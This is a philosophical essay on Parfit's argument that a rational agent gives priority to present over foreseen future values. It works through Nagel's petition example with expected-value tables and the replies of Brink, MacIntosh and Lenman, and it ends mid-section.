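# Whether a rational agent can defer to its future values: Parfit's argument for giving priority to present ones

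## What it means to defer to a future value

People's values change as they grow older, and they can often see some of the changes coming. A student who despises money may know, from watching her older relatives, that she will probably care about it at fifty. Philosophers disagree about how much a value she foresees but does not yet hold should influence what she decides today. Derek Parfit (1984) argued in *Reasons and Persons* that nobody can rationally give equal weight to an ideal he judges better justified and one he judges worse justified, so a rational agent gives priority to the values he now accepts. The same difficulty arises in the study of prudence, a person's care for his own future. Bricker argues in *Prudence* that we must judge whether someone lived prudently by that person's own concept of the good, and then faces the problem that this concept keeps changing.

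The example in section 60 of Parfit's book comes from Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). A young man now values "sex, spontaneity, frequent risks, and strong emotions". He believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. Parfit adds that the young man might sign petitions or support political movements that could embarrass his more conservative middle-aged self or restrict what that self can do. Suppose he is twenty-five and has a petition in front of him.

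He might act on his present values. Nagel thinks the man can deny his future values any claim on him if he is convinced enough that they are worthless, and that he will then regard his present values as valid for the later years too. He therefore signs, and his own disapproval at forty-five matters no more to him than that of a stranger with bad judgement.

He might instead weigh present and future values equally. Nagel describes this as treating both sets like preferences, under the higher principle "Live in the life-style of your choice." Each set then gives him reasons, and he needs to take some care not to close off a respectable career. Whether he signs depends on how much the cause matters to him now and how much signing would hurt him later.

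A person who defers to his future values lets them decide what he does now. Nagel does not offer this option, and few people would adopt it completely, since it would mean living at twenty-five by the values they expect to hold at forty-five. A milder form is familiar. Parfit considers someone who expects to grow wiser with experience and so thinks his future values deserve more weight than his present ones.

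Deferring to a future value here means letting it determine or influence what one values or does now. The young man defers if he lets his future values settle the matter, and defers to a lesser degree if he gives them the same weight as his present ones.

Much ordinary forethought involves no deference. The young man may save money because he could spend it on a motorcycle as well as a mortgage. He may also dislike the prospect of being miserable at forty-five, whatever the cause. Parfit points out that a claustrophobic person's strong desire to escape from a room they know to be safe may be irrational, and if so, it gives them no direct reason to leave. But the desire makes them intensely dislike being in the room, and they do have a reason to get away from what they intensely dislike. Similarly, the young man can think status not worth pursuing and still want to spare his older self the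 distress of lacking it. He would be acting on a concern about distress that he already has.

### Values and mere desires

Parfit uses the word "desire" broadly, to include all intentions, projects and aims. It therefore covers both values and mere desires, which work very differently when they change. A value, or ideal, is a judgement that something is worth wanting or doing, and the person who holds it can think it better or worse justified. A mere desire is a want that can come and go without any change in what the person judges worthwhile. Parfit loves cold showers and remarks that other people hate them, and neither desire is irrational. If he came to hate them at sixty, he would have no reason to think he had been wrong to love them at forty.

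Parfit remarks that someone's reason for reading a book is seldom just that he wants to. His reason may be that the book is witty, say, or that it explains something he would like to understand. If he later decides that the wit was feeble and the explanation bogus, he has to admit that he misjudged the book. He has changed his mind, in the sense that he loses (or gains) a desire because the value judgement behind it has changed. When somebody goes off cold showers, his taste has changed and he has no judgement to correct. Desires that fade in this way raise a separate problem for prudence, especially once they are past.

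Nagel does not say which kind of change the young man expects. Perhaps he only expects to get tired, so that late nights and narrow escapes will stop being fun. That would be a change of taste, and equal weighing looks sensible. He would be foolish to furnish a home for twenty years on the assumption that he will always enjoy sleeping on the floor. But perhaps he thinks that a life spent guarding one's position is a poor one, and expects to stop thinking so. Equal weighing would then mean giving full weight to a judgement he believes is mistaken. Parfit's argument about values concerns only this second kind of change. Actual cases are often mixed, because people who have lost the energy for risk also tend to find arguments against it.

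### Most reason and rationality

Parfit distinguishes what a person has most reason to do from what it is rational for him to do given his beliefs. In his example, someone has poisoned my wine and I have no way of knowing it. Drinking the wine is not what I have most reason to do, but I do not act irrationally if I drink it. Most of Parfit's book is about what people have most reason to do, but he says that his discussion of changes of mind is about what it is rational for them to do.

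Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, makes nearly the same distinction. Objective reasons depend on the facts of the agent's situation, whether or not he is aware of them, while subjective reasons depend on what he believes or could reasonably believe. Brink gives objective reasons a certain primacy because people deliberate to work out what the facts favour, and because we identify the subjectively rational act by asking what would be objectively rational if the agent's beliefs were true.

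What the young man has most reason to do can differ from what it is rational for him to do. Suppose there is a truth about how to live, and the man of forty-five is right about it. The young man may then have most reason to keep his name off the petition. Yet it may still be rational for him to sign, since, like the man with the wine, he has no belief or information that counts against what he is doing. This limits what an argument about rationality can establish. Brink treats prudence primarily as a theory of objective reasons, and someone who shares that view could grant that the young man signs rationally but maintain that he had better reason to refuse. Parfit himself does not strictly separate the two questions, since he states his conclusion in terms of both reasons for acting and what a rational agent must do.

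### The Self-interest Theory and the Present-aim Theory

Parfit argues against the Self-interest Theory (S). According to S, each person has most reason to do what is best for himself over his whole life, and it is irrational for anyone to do what he believes will be worse for himself.

Whether this means the young man must count his future values depends on what makes a life go well, and Parfit distinguishes three accounts. On the hedonistic account, it is happiness. On the objective-list account, certain things, such as knowledge or the development of one's abilities, are good for people whether or not they want them. On the desire-fulfilment account, what is best for someone is whatever best fulfils his desires throughout his life. The young man's later attachment to security matters only through its effect on his happiness if he is a hedonist, but it matters directly if he accepts the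 desire-fulfilment account, because it is one of his own desires and will be either fulfilled or not. Parfit directs this part of his argument at people who accept the desire-fulfilment version of S.

They are also committed to temporal neutrality, the requirement that the timing of a benefit, harm or desire within a life makes no difference in itself to its weight. A later event may count for less because it is less likely to happen, but never merely because it is later. Brink shows that a person may still devote more resources to the prime of his life if he will get more out of them then, and may discount for the chance that he will not be alive. He may even prefer a life that improves to one that declines, provided he thinks the improvement makes the life as a whole better. A parent who cares equally about two children may spend far more on the one with a serious disability, and Brink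 thinks equal concern for the parts of one's own life allows the same sort of flexibility.

However, S does not let the young man act on his contempt for security. On the desire-fulfilment version, what is best for him is the fulfilment of his desires over his whole life. These include his desire for security at forty-five, which can count for less if it is weak or improbable, but not because of its date. If he discounted it because he now thinks it worthless, he would be judging his whole life from the standpoint of one moment in it. As Parfit points out, S allows an agent to single out himself from other people, but not to single out the time of acting.

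Brink reports that the traditional defence of temporal neutrality appeals to compensation, because the person who makes the sacrifice now is the same person who enjoys the greater good later. This defence works well for dental care, one of his examples, but less well for the young man, who would give up something he thinks valuable for something he now thinks worthless, although he will be glad to have it when he receives it.

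The rival view is the Present-aim Theory, or P. According to P, each person has most reason to do what best fulfils his present aims. Parfit sets out three versions:

- On the instrumental version, the agent's present desires count as they stand, and reason has a say only in the choice of means.
- The deliberative version replaces these with the desires he would have if he knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and were free from distorting influences.
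- The critical version excludes irrational aims and may treat others as rationally required. It can also take account of the agent's values, ideals and moral beliefs.

Parfit defends the critical version. He argues that an aim can be irrational even if it rests on no false belief, and imagines a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. This man would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild discomfort on a Wednesday. On P, the young man should sign if signing best fulfils what he now wants and values, as long as his aims are not defective in a similar way.

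P can give a person reason to care about his future, so it differs from the advice to live for the moment. Parfit describes someone in agony that will end for good in another minute. He could stop it at once by pressing a button, but it would return within a few minutes and last fifty years. A person who cared only about his present state of mind would press the button. Most people care now about the next fifty years, and on P that present concern gives them reason not to press it. Parfit allows that the critical version of P might require everyone to care equally about all the parts of his future, as long as this need not be his dominant concern. In the young man's case, then, the two theories disagree about whether he must count desires he does not yet have, not about whether he should care about his future. This question would hardly arise for a person whose strongest desires stayed the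 same throughout life.

Parfit weighs S against P in Part Two of *Reasons and Persons*. In *Introduction to the Collection*, Sauchelli follows Brian Hedden in finding three main arguments against S there: that other concerns may be no less rational than concern for one's own well-being, that S is relative to persons yet neutral between times, and that a bias towards some times over others may not be irrational. The argument about changing values comes in chapter 8, on attitudes to time. Parfit also uses it against the claim that any reason a person will have later is already a reason for him.

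### Credence, utility and expected value

The young man expects his values to change but is not certain that they will. A credence, written Cr, is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, and a utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. The expected value of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by one's credence in that outcome. In Parfit's example, an act with nine chances in ten of bringing a benefit *B*, and one in ten of losing a benefit twice as large, has an expected benefit of 0.9*B* − 0.2*B*, or 0.7*B*.

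Now give the petition some invented numbers. By the young man's present values, signing is worth 6 more than not signing. By the values he expects to hold at forty-five, it is worth 10 less. His credence that the change will happen is 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for keeping the values he has. The expected value of signing, by the values he will hold later, is

0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 6 = −6.8.

If he acts on his present values, he ignores this figure and signs. If he weighs present and future values equally, he adds it to the 6 from his present values, gets −0.8, and refuses by a narrow margin. The outcome depends on how sure he is of the change, as the second column of results shows.

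| Policy | Cr(change) = 0.8 | Cr(change) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Act on present values | 6: sign | 6: sign |
| Weigh both equally | −0.8: refuse | 4: sign |
| Let future values decide | −6.8: refuse | −2: refuse |

With these utilities, someone who gives his present and future values equal weight signs whenever his credence that the change will happen is below 0.75, while someone who lets his future values decide signs only if it is below 0.375.

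The sum assumes that a single scale can measure both the enthusiasm of a man of twenty-five and the embarrassment of a man of forty-five. This is a large assumption, but anyone who holds the desire-fulfilment version of S needs something like it, because he has to compare the strengths of one person's desires at different ages. The only credence in the sum is the young man's confidence that he *will* hold the later values. The sum omits his confidence that those values are *justified*, so he could be almost certain that status and wealth are not worth pursuing and the equal weigher would still get the same results.

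## Parfit's argument, premise by premise

The argument in section 60 starts from a reply that a defender of the Self-interest Theory (S) might give. Hardly anyone thinks people must go on trying to fulfil all the desires they once had but have since lost. The defender can say that someone may ignore a desire he lost by changing his mind, because it rested on a judgement he now rejects. Parfit finds this plausible, except where the person regards the change as a corruption. Parfit then applies the same reasoning to the future. A desire that a later change of mind will produce also rests on a judgement the person now rejects, yet S tells him to count it in full.

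The comparison is a problem for S, but it shows only what a rational agent may do. If the young man may ignore a value he has given up, perhaps he may also ignore one he has not yet adopted. Parfit, however, concludes that a rational agent *must* give priority to the values he now accepts. To get from "may" to "must", Parfit needs an argument about what giving equal weight involves.

### The steps

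Parfit gives this argument in a few paragraphs and does not number its premises. The full argument is roughly as follows, with notes on which steps are in his text and which the reader has to supply.

1. Values are not mere preferences, and one value can be better justified than another. (Parfit)
2. To hold a value is to think it better justified than the rival values one rejects. (Supplied)
3. The young man expects to hold values that he now rejects. (Parfit, from Nagel)
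4. To give two values equal weight is to treat them as equally justified. (Supplied)
5. Nobody can coherently treat two values as equally justified while thinking one of them better justified. (Supplied)
6. So the young man cannot rationally give equal weight to his present and his predicted values. (Parfit)
7. Nor can he rationally give more weight to the values he thinks worse justified. (Supplied)
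8. So a rational agent gives priority to the values he now accepts. (Parfit)

Parfit himself goes almost directly from step 3 to step 6. He says the equal weigher would give the same weight to what he believes justified and to what he believes "worthless or contemptible", and that this is clearly irrational. Steps 4 and 5 are an attempt to explain why it is irrational.

In step 1, Parfit claims only that we cannot accept what S requires *if* we believe that our values can be more or less justified. The argument therefore does not apply to a man who regards his love of danger as a taste, like a taste for cold showers. Parfit thinks equal weighing could be rational only for someone who treats his ideals as tastes.

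Step 2 is true only of rival values, where holding one means rejecting the other. Someone can value both friendship and scholarship without rejecting either. If the young man thought adventure and security equally worthwhile, and expected only his attention to move from one to the other, the argument would not apply to him. Step 2 also requires only that he think his present values better than their rivals, whereas Parfit describes a man who finds his future values contemptible and sees no worth in them. Another man might think risk and security both decent ways to live, but risk somewhat better. That judgement is enough to get the argument to step 6, but it is much less obvious that he would be irrational to give the two equal weight, especially if he thought the difference small.

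Without step 7, the argument would rule out giving equal weight to the young man's present and future values, but he could still let his future values decide. Parfit considers an apparent exception, someone who expects to grow wiser. He replies that if this person can already tell which view he will come to hold, he has in effect adopted it.

Most of the difficulty lies in step 4, because "weight" has two meanings. It can mean how highly a person rates a value, or how much he lets it count when he decides what to do. On the first meaning, step 4 is close to a definition, since rating two ideals equally is much the same as thinking them equally justified. On the second, it is a claim about conduct that a person might well deny. He could think security worthless and still, as a matter of policy, let his later wish for it count in full.

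### The analogy with belief

Parfit supports the argument by comparing values with beliefs. He thinks the point about values is clearer when a desire rests on a moral belief, and clearer still if moral beliefs can be simply true. Nobody can honestly say, "It is raining, but I do not now believe that it is raining." Philosophers call the problem with such sentences Moore's paradox, after G. E. Moore.

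The sentence is puzzling because it is not a contradiction, yet I cannot believe it and be right. Rain may be falling while I sit indoors with the curtains drawn, unaware of it, and a friend outside could truly say so. But suppose I now believe "*p*, and I do not now believe *p*". Then I believe *p*, which makes the second half false. So the whole sentence is false whenever I believe it.

The problem disappears when the second half is about another time. Parfit points out that we can honestly say that *p* is true, that we used not to believe it, and that we may stop believing it. My believing *p* today does not determine whether I believed it ten years ago or will believe it in twenty years. Likewise, I can say that *p* is true but my neighbour does not believe it.

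The same test can be applied when *p* is a claim about value. The young man can say, "Risk is a better thing to live for than security, but at forty-five I shall not think so," and he does believe this. He cannot honestly say, "Risk is a better thing to live for than security, but I do not now think so." His present values have a special status for him because he is judging in the present. At forty-five, the values he has then will have the same status. This partly answers the complaint that he arbitrarily favours one moment of his life. He is trying to favour what is justified, and whatever he takes to be justified will be something he accepts at the time.

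However, the analogy does not prove step 4, because the equal weigher does not assert a sentence like Moore's. His position is "Security is worthless, and I shall let my later desire for it count in full," and neither half expresses a belief that the other half denies he has. His position is absurd only if letting the desire count in full means thinking the value behind it just as good. He would then be committed to something like "Risk is better than security, but I think they are equally good," which is as absurd as the sentence about the rain.

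Moore's paradox is also about belief, not action. I may believe that I locked the front door and still walk back to check, because a burglary would be far worse for me than the walk. That is not absurd, and I still believe that I locked it.

### Irrational or impossible

Parfit says that giving equal weight to both sets of values is clearly irrational and "may even be logically impossible". It is hard to defend both claims at once, because nobody can be irrational for doing something impossible, though someone might be irrational for trying.

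The charge of impossibility fits the first meaning of "weight". If giving weight to a value is just rating it, then a man who rates risk above security cannot also rate them equally. Parfit comes close to saying this when he suggests that it may be absurd to tell a person not to rate highest the values he does rate highest. On this reading S requires something nobody can do, which is a serious fault in a theory about how to act. But the young man, like everyone else, would then give priority to his present values however badly he reasoned, so doing this could not be what distinguishes a rational agent.

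Even in this sense, "impossible" may be too strong. A man may sincerely say that money is unimportant and yet, whenever he compares the lives of two friends, judge that the richer one has done better. He seems to hold two inconsistent rankings. People are often incoherent in this way, and it could not be a fault in their thinking if it were impossible.

On the second meaning, equal weighing is plainly possible. In the petition example, the young man can count the −10 from his later values in full, arrive at −0.8 and decline to sign, without pretending to admire wealth. Parfit therefore has to show that there is something wrong with what the young man does, and he relies mainly on describing it. The description has some force. If a friend asked the young man why he had not signed, he would have to say that he thought the cause a good one and the considerations that held him back contemptible.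 This looks like weakness of will, which is acting against one's own judgement of what is best.

But counting the later desire is weakness of will only if he has no other reason to count it. If he thinks that fulfilling it will be good for him, whatever he thinks of its object, he has not acted against his judgement. Step 4 rules this out without argument. I think Parfit needs the charge of irrationality more than the charge of impossibility, because only the charge of irrationality implies a requirement that an agent could fail to meet. But step 4 is also hardest to defend when the charge is irrationality.

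### Nagel's timeless reasons

Nagel had his own grounds for denying that the young man's reasons depend on a date. In *The Possibility of Altruism* he argues that every genuine reason is timeless. According to Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, a timeless reason is a reason for any act of a kind that promotes a certain end, whenever the act takes place. A dated reason is a timeless one that applies at the moment of action. Piper's chapter *Nagel's Internalism* uses Nagel's example of a future holiday in Italy. The holiday is a reason to speak Italian on arrival, so it is also a reason to enrol in a beginners' class and learn Italian now. Nagel thinks that someone who accepted only dated reasons would have no reason to prepare for anything, and would fail to see himself as one person who lasts through time.

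The young man may look like someone of this kind, because he foresees that he will want security and declines to prepare for it. Nagel answers that if the young man is convinced that his later values are worthless, he can state his position in terms of timeless reasons. He signs because the cause is good and respectability is not worth protecting, and neither reason depends on his age. He thinks he will have just as much reason to sign at forty-five but will no longer see it. He also doesn't have to disown his older self because, as Piper observes, a person can change his mind about centrally important matters and still be the same person.

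Parfit accepts that the young man can state his reasons in this form, but replies that they are still relative to a time and a person in another sense. The young man is trying to act on timelessly valid values, but the best he can do is to act on those he *now* believes to be valid. According to the Present-aim Theory, this is what he should do. Parfit adds that the critical version of the theory might also require him to believe in the values that really are timelessly valid.

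In a comparable case, one exam candidate is told to write down the correct answer, and another is told to write down what he believes to be the correct answer. Both will do the same thing, because each can write down the correct answer only by writing what he believes it to be. But the examiner cannot treat the two instructions as equivalent, because a candidate who sincerely writes a wrong answer has followed the second and not the first.

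Parfit is right about what it is rational for the young man to do given his beliefs. Nagel's timeless formula can direct him only to the values he now accepts. MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, notes that Nagel does not know what the timeless reasons are, which leaves the young man with even less guidance. Nagel's formula still matters to the question of what the young man has most reason to do. If some values are timelessly valid, they give him the same reasons at twenty-five and at forty-five, and only his beliefs about those reasons change.

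In section 61 Parfit also concludes that a person's present values give him reasons, that a change of mind will give him contrary ones, and that the force of these reasons therefore does not extend over time. His rejoinder to Nagel shows only that the young man has to rely on his present beliefs about reasons, which is compatible with the reasons themselves lasting for his whole life. To support the stronger claim, Parfit would have to say that accepting a value is enough to create a reason.

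MacIntosh defends the theory that a person's desires are his reasons, and argues that the theory of timeless reasons largely reduces to it. On his account, a value can justify an act only while the person holds it. So the young man's future values cannot yet justify anything, even if they are no worse than his present ones.

MacIntosh can therefore conclude that present values have priority without relying on steps 1 and 2. But his reasoning also applies to mere desires, so he has to explain why it is ever irrational to neglect a desire one only expects to have. He argues that his theory counts prudence as rational in exactly the cases where it is. Parfit doesn't have to explain this because his argument is restricted to values, but it depends on the idea that values can be better or worse justified.

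Parfit allows that future reasons can count now. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, reports that Parfit thinks a main weakness of subjectivism about reasons is that it cannot account for the present authority of future reasons. This is compatible with giving priority to present values if some future reasons do not depend on a judgement the person now rejects. The young man can expect that at forty-five he will have a reason to avoid agony, and he can take account of that reason today because he already thinks agony worth avoiding.

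### Whether the conclusion is trivial

If the young man can only act on what he now believes, Parfit's advice may be trivial, because "Give priority to the values you now accept" sounds much like "Value most what you value most."

A truism can refute a theory that conflicts with it. Suppose a theory of belief required a historian to give equal credence to every date she has ever assigned, or will ever assign, to a manuscript. Having decided that it comes from the twelfth century, she would have to treat her old opinion that it comes from the tenth as equally likely. She cannot do this while keeping her present belief, and that would be a good objection to the theory even though it is obvious. If S required the young man to rate his present and future values equally, Parfit could refute it in the same way.

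S probably does not require this. In *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, Brink understands prudence as the view that a person's present and future interests give him equally strong objective reasons. A person can accept that view without admiring everything he will later want. The young man might rate risk far above security and also believe that getting what he wants at forty-five will matter as much to how his life goes as getting what he wants now. What it is rational for him to do depends partly on his beliefs, including this one, so he might rationally refuse to sign.

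The truism does not show that this young man is irrational, because he does value most what he values most. To show that, Parfit needs the stronger conclusion that a person must also give his present values more weight *in deciding what to do*. This conclusion, which would defeat S, is not trivial, and it needs step 4 in its disputable sense. The charge of triviality is therefore correct only about the weaker conclusion, which follows easily from Moore's paradox.

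People can fail to act as the stronger conclusion requires. Suppose the young man's relatives tell him that he will think differently when he is older. He believes them, but also believes that his later view will be wrong. If he gives in and keeps his name off the petition merely because his view will change, he has let the prediction override his judgement of what is worthwhile. This violates Parfit's conclusion, and most people would probably agree that he has made a mistake. He is harder to criticize if he has thought about his interests and concluded that they include his later desires.

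### How much priority follows

Even if all eight steps are sound, they do not determine how much priority the young man's present values should have. Step 6 rules out giving his future values equal weight, and step 7 rules out giving them more. The argument is consistent with any lower weight, from none at all to almost as much as his present values.

The petition shows how little difference this may make. In the earlier sum, the values the young man now accepts contribute 7.2 in favour of signing, including 1.2 for the chance that he keeps them, and the values he rejects contribute −8. If he multiplies the contribution of the rejected values by a weight *w*, the total is

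7.2 − 8*w*.

If *w* = 1, he weighs the values equally and the total is −0.8, as before. If he discounts the rejected values by 5 per cent (*w* = 0.95), he gives priority to his present values, but the total is −0.4 and he still refuses to sign, as he would if he weighed them equally. He signs only if *w* is below 0.9.

A man who thinks his later values contemptible would presumably set *w* much lower, perhaps at zero. But that low weight results from how poor he thinks those values are, and the general conclusion applies equally to someone who thinks his later values only slightly worse. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew proposes that a person facing such a choice should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. If those values are judgements that can be better or worse justified, Parfit's argument is a reason against giving every self an equal say, but it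 allows the present self to have only slightly more say than the rest.

There is also a gap between accepting a value and acting on it, even when future values are left out. So far the young man has been sure which ideal is better. Suppose instead that he is only fairly confident, with a credence of 0.6 in the judgement *q* that a life of risk is better than a life of security. He must choose between joining a touring circus and taking a permanent post. If *q* is true, the circus is worth 10 to him and the post is worth nothing. If *q* is false, the circus is worth nothing and the post is worth 20.

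MacIntosh states the standard rule for such choices, which is to take the act with the highest expected utility. The circus has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and the post has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 20 = 8. By this rule the young man should take the post, even though he believes that risk is the better ideal.

| Cr(*q*) | Circus | Post | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | Post |
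| 0.6 | 6 | 8 | Post |
| 0.7 | 7 | 6 | Circus |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2 | Circus |

The first row shows what he would do if he thought the two ideals equally likely to be right. His greater confidence in *q* narrows the gap between the options from 5 to 2, so the value he accepts carries more weight than its rival, but not enough to change the choice. The circus ranks higher only when his credence in *q* is above two-thirds.

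The problem would remain even if a credence of 0.6 were too low to count as accepting a value. With a credence of 0.9, the circus has an expected value of 9, but the post would have an expected value of 10 if it were worth 100 in the event that *q* is false. Unless the young man is certain, a large enough difference in the stakes can outweigh his conviction.

A more serious objection is that the example puts both ideals on one scale. It assumes that the young man can compare how much the circus matters if risk is the better ideal with how much the post matters if security is. He may not know how to make this comparison, and Parfit's argument includes no method for it. But if he does not make it, he cannot conclude that he should act on *q* either. He would need another rule for choosing when he is unsure what is worthwhile, and the argument does not provide one.

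The young man would not be deferring to his future values by taking the post. He would make the same choice if he expected his values never to change, since the calculation uses only his present credence and his present estimates of what is at stake. If giving priority to present values means acting on his whole present outlook, including his doubts, he does so by taking the post. If it means acting on the ideal he now thinks better justified, he fails to do so, but Parfit's argument gives no reason to think he is irrational.

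## Whether one can give weight to a value one rejects

An atheist choosing a restaurant for dinner with a Muslim friend may rule out every place that serves no halal food. She gives weight to her friend's religion, perhaps as much as she would if it were her own, without thinking it any more likely to be true. She may want him to enjoy the meal, or think he should have a say because he will be eating too.

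The young man with the petition could treat his predicted love of security in the same way. Parfit's argument must rule this out, and whether it can do so depends on what the young man is giving weight to.

### Truth, satisfaction and standing

He may be giving weight to the *truth* of his later judgement, that is, to the chance that security really is worth living for. This weight is just his credence that the man of forty-five will be right, so he has little choice about it. If that credence is 0.1, he cannot coherently treat the later judgement as being as likely as not to be right, and he could give it more weight only by becoming less sure of his own view. Parfit's comparison with belief applies directly here.

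Someone who seems to give weight to a future value he now rejects may instead be giving weight to his later satisfaction, or to the distress he will feel if he does not get what he then wants. Similarly, a father who thinks football is pointless can be sorry when his daughter's team loses, and can drive her to training every week, without admiring the game.

Or he may think that his later self has *standing*, a claim to a say in the decision because that later self will have to live with the result. Someone who co-owns a flat with his sister ought to ask her before he paints the hall, even if he thinks her taste is terrible and expects her to get used to any colour he picks.

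Respect for the later self's standing can give the young man a reason that concern for his later satisfaction does not, if the later self will never find out what he did. Suppose the petition goes into an archive where nobody reads it, and the young man forgets that he signed. He will feel no distress at forty-five, so concern for his feelings gives him no reason to refuse. But he could still think, as he signs, that he is putting down the name of a man who would have objected. The desire-fulfilment version of the Self-interest Theory (S) also counts this as a loss, since events can thwart a desire without the person's knowing. Its defenders therefore need to explain why the young man should care about the unnoticed thwarting of a desire he now thinks contemptible, and they cannot appeal to his later distress.

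The young man can say "Security is worthless, and I shall be miserable without it" or "Security is worthless, and the man who will want it should have a say" without the absurdity of Moore's sentence about the rain. The analogy with belief matters to these cases only indirectly, because his opinion of a value can affect how much he minds leaving it unsatisfied. If his shame at forty-five will be a snob's shame at having once had poor friends, he may think it deserves no sympathy. But that judgement doesn't follow from rejecting the value alone, and the father at the football match makes the opposite one.

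Parfit could reply that concern for distress and respect for a later self's say in the decision are values the young man already holds, so if he refuses to sign because of them, he is still giving priority to his present values. This is true, but it weakens Parfit's case against S considerably, because S would no longer require anything irrational of a person whose present values included equal respect for his later self's aims. Parfit could then object only that S requires the same of everyone, including people who have no such respect.

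### The embarrassing petition

Suppose the petition calls for abolishing inherited wealth, and the organisers publish the signatories' names. At forty-five the young man will be a solicitor with rich clients. In the earlier sum, the values he now accepts contributed 7.2 in favour of signing, and those he rejects contributed 0.8 × −10, which he could multiply by a weight *w*.

That sum treated the loss of 10 as a single item. But part of it is embarrassment, which the young man can mind now without any respect for what causes it, and the rest is loss of status, which he thinks worthless. Say the embarrassment accounts for 4 and the status for 6. If he counts the embarrassment in full and applies *w* only to the status, the total is

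7.2 − (0.8 × 4) − (0.8 × 6*w*) = 4 − 4.8*w*.

If he gives status no weight (*w* = 0), the total is 4 and he signs. He refuses only if he gives status more than five-sixths of the weight his later self will give it. The result changes if more of the loss is embarrassment.

| Embarrassment | Status | Total if status counts for nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7.2 | Sign |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | Sign |
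| 8 | 2 | 0.8 | Sign |
| 10 | 0 | −0.8 | Refuse |

In the last row, the young man refuses to sign although he gives no weight to the value he rejects. An observer who saw only the refusal could not tell whether he had weighed his future values equally with his present ones or had wanted to spare himself future distress. So Parfit's argument does not show that he must sign, even if he is certain that status is worthless. The argument applies to the middle rows, where concern for distress is not enough to stop him from signing and he would need some other reason to give weight to status.

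Standing could be that reason. In *The Politics of the Self*, Lenman (2009) adapts contractualism, the moral theory that I should not treat you in ways I could not justify to you. In his version, my present self is similarly constrained in how it treats my earlier and later selves. The ideal is to make choices about the direction of my life that I can accept now and at every other time.

Lenman does not give every self a veto. He imagines Derek, who falls in with neo-Nazis as a teenager and later comes to hold humane and liberal views. Young Derek would despise the older Derek's life, but the older Derek may dismiss this opinion as unreasonable, just as contractualists do not think they have to satisfy unreasonable people. The older Derek judges what is reasonable by his present outlook, since he has no other, though he can revise it one part at a time.

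The young man can therefore deny his later self a say only by judging him unreasonable, which is a harsher verdict than judging him wrong. Many people think their neighbours care too much about money but still give some weight to their wishes about a shared driveway. If the young man merely finds the solicitor's outlook dull, he has no ground for ignoring it.

Lenman also suggests looking for a life that both selves could approve of. A Christian conservative and a secular liberal will disagree about whether a pioneering trade unionist lived well, but both may admire a dedicated doctor. Someone who expects to change from one outlook to the other could become a doctor. Similarly, the young man might find a way to help the poor that he will still be proud of at forty-five. If there is no such life, Lenman accepts that the problem may have no solution. He thinks a person who didn't care about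 living acceptably to his other selves would be very odd, but not necessarily irrational. On this account, standing gives the young man a reason because he cares about living a life he can later accept.

### Being true to oneself

Brink (2003) argues in *Prudence and Authenticity* that authenticity, understood as being true to oneself, supports temporal neutrality. He is responding to the worry that a person is false to herself if she holds back for the sake of a value she does not share. Authenticity appears to require her to act on the ideals she reflectively and sincerely accepts at the time, while prudence, which is temporally neutral, appears to require her to subordinate those ideals to her later ones, or at least pursue them less wholeheartedly.

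*Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* argues that a person should be true to a self that exists for her whole life, and that her past, present and future are equally parts of it. If she attends only to the ideals she has today, she is true to only one part of herself, so she has to be true to all her reasonable ideals, including those she held in the past or will hold later.

An obvious difficulty is that only the present self is there to decide. Brink answers by comparing a person to a nation, whose representatives can act on behalf of the whole population and in its interest, although the whole population does not gather to pass laws. Similarly, the present self can represent a person most of whose life is in the past or the future. This helps to explain how a whole life can have an agent, but it does not settle the young man's problem. A member of parliament may think her job is to vote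 as her constituents wish, or to vote for what she judges to be good for them. If the present self should likewise use its own judgement, the young man could sign and still represent his whole life faithfully.

What neutrality requires of him depends on what is good for him. Brink treats neutrality as a constraint on how goods are distributed over a life, which leaves open what the goods are. If they are objective goods such as knowledge and friendship, neutrality applies to those goods and not to desires. A year of friendship at forty-five then matters as much as a similar year at twenty-five, but a year of prestige may add nothing at either age if prestige is worthless.

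Brink works through the possibilities with a woman whom he calls Before when she makes the choice and After when her ideals have changed. He points out that Before can often avoid the conflict by acting on her ideals and so keeping them. Where she cannot avoid it, what she has most reason to do depends on the merits of the two sets of ideals:

- If After's ideals are better, Before has reason to favour them, whether or not she can see this. If their merits are within her reach, it is also what she should do given what she could reasonably believe.
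- If both sets are worthless, she should find a third ideal that has some merit and act on that.
- If both sets are valuable to a comparable degree, she should moderate her pursuit of the present ones so that she can achieve substantial success in both.

One of Brink's examples of comparable ideals is someone who could excel as a professional athlete by sacrificing her education and perhaps her health, but who will later want professional and personal success of other kinds. If she can keep up her studies while she competes, neutrality favours doing so. If she cannot combine the two, Brink allows her either to settle for modest success in both or to pursue one wholeheartedly, provided she chooses it by a coin flip or another method that gives each ideal an equal chance. He admits that neither course is attractive, but thinks such dilemmas are rare.

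So neutrality about objective goods does not require anyone to put later ideals above her present ones just because they are later. If a life spent guarding one's position is worthless, the solicitor's attachment to it has no more claim on the young man than Before's inferior ideals have on her. If security and risk are both worthwhile, he has to leave some room for security. He might sign the petition but avoid anything that would give him a criminal record.

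This account of neutrality avoids Parfit's objection because it abandons the desire-fulfilment theory he was attacking and does not give equal weight to better and worse ideals. The young man must still rely on his own judgement to decide which ideals are reasonable, but Brink can accept this because he treats prudence primarily as a theory of what people have most reason to do. He and Parfit may still disagree about a man who thinks security a decent ideal but slightly inferior to risk. Parfit's conclusion implies that such a man must give risk some priority, whereas Brink recommends a kind of neutrality between ideals of comparable value. Since "comparable" is vague, the disagreement may make little practical difference.

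### Whether the later self has a complaint

Suppose three sisters have inherited a house, and the eldest has to decide when to sell it. They all want as much money as possible, but they disagree about whether prices will rise. The eldest asks the others for their forecasts, uses them to adjust her own, and acts on the result. If prices then fall, one sister may say that her own forecast was better, but she can't say that the eldest treated her unfairly.

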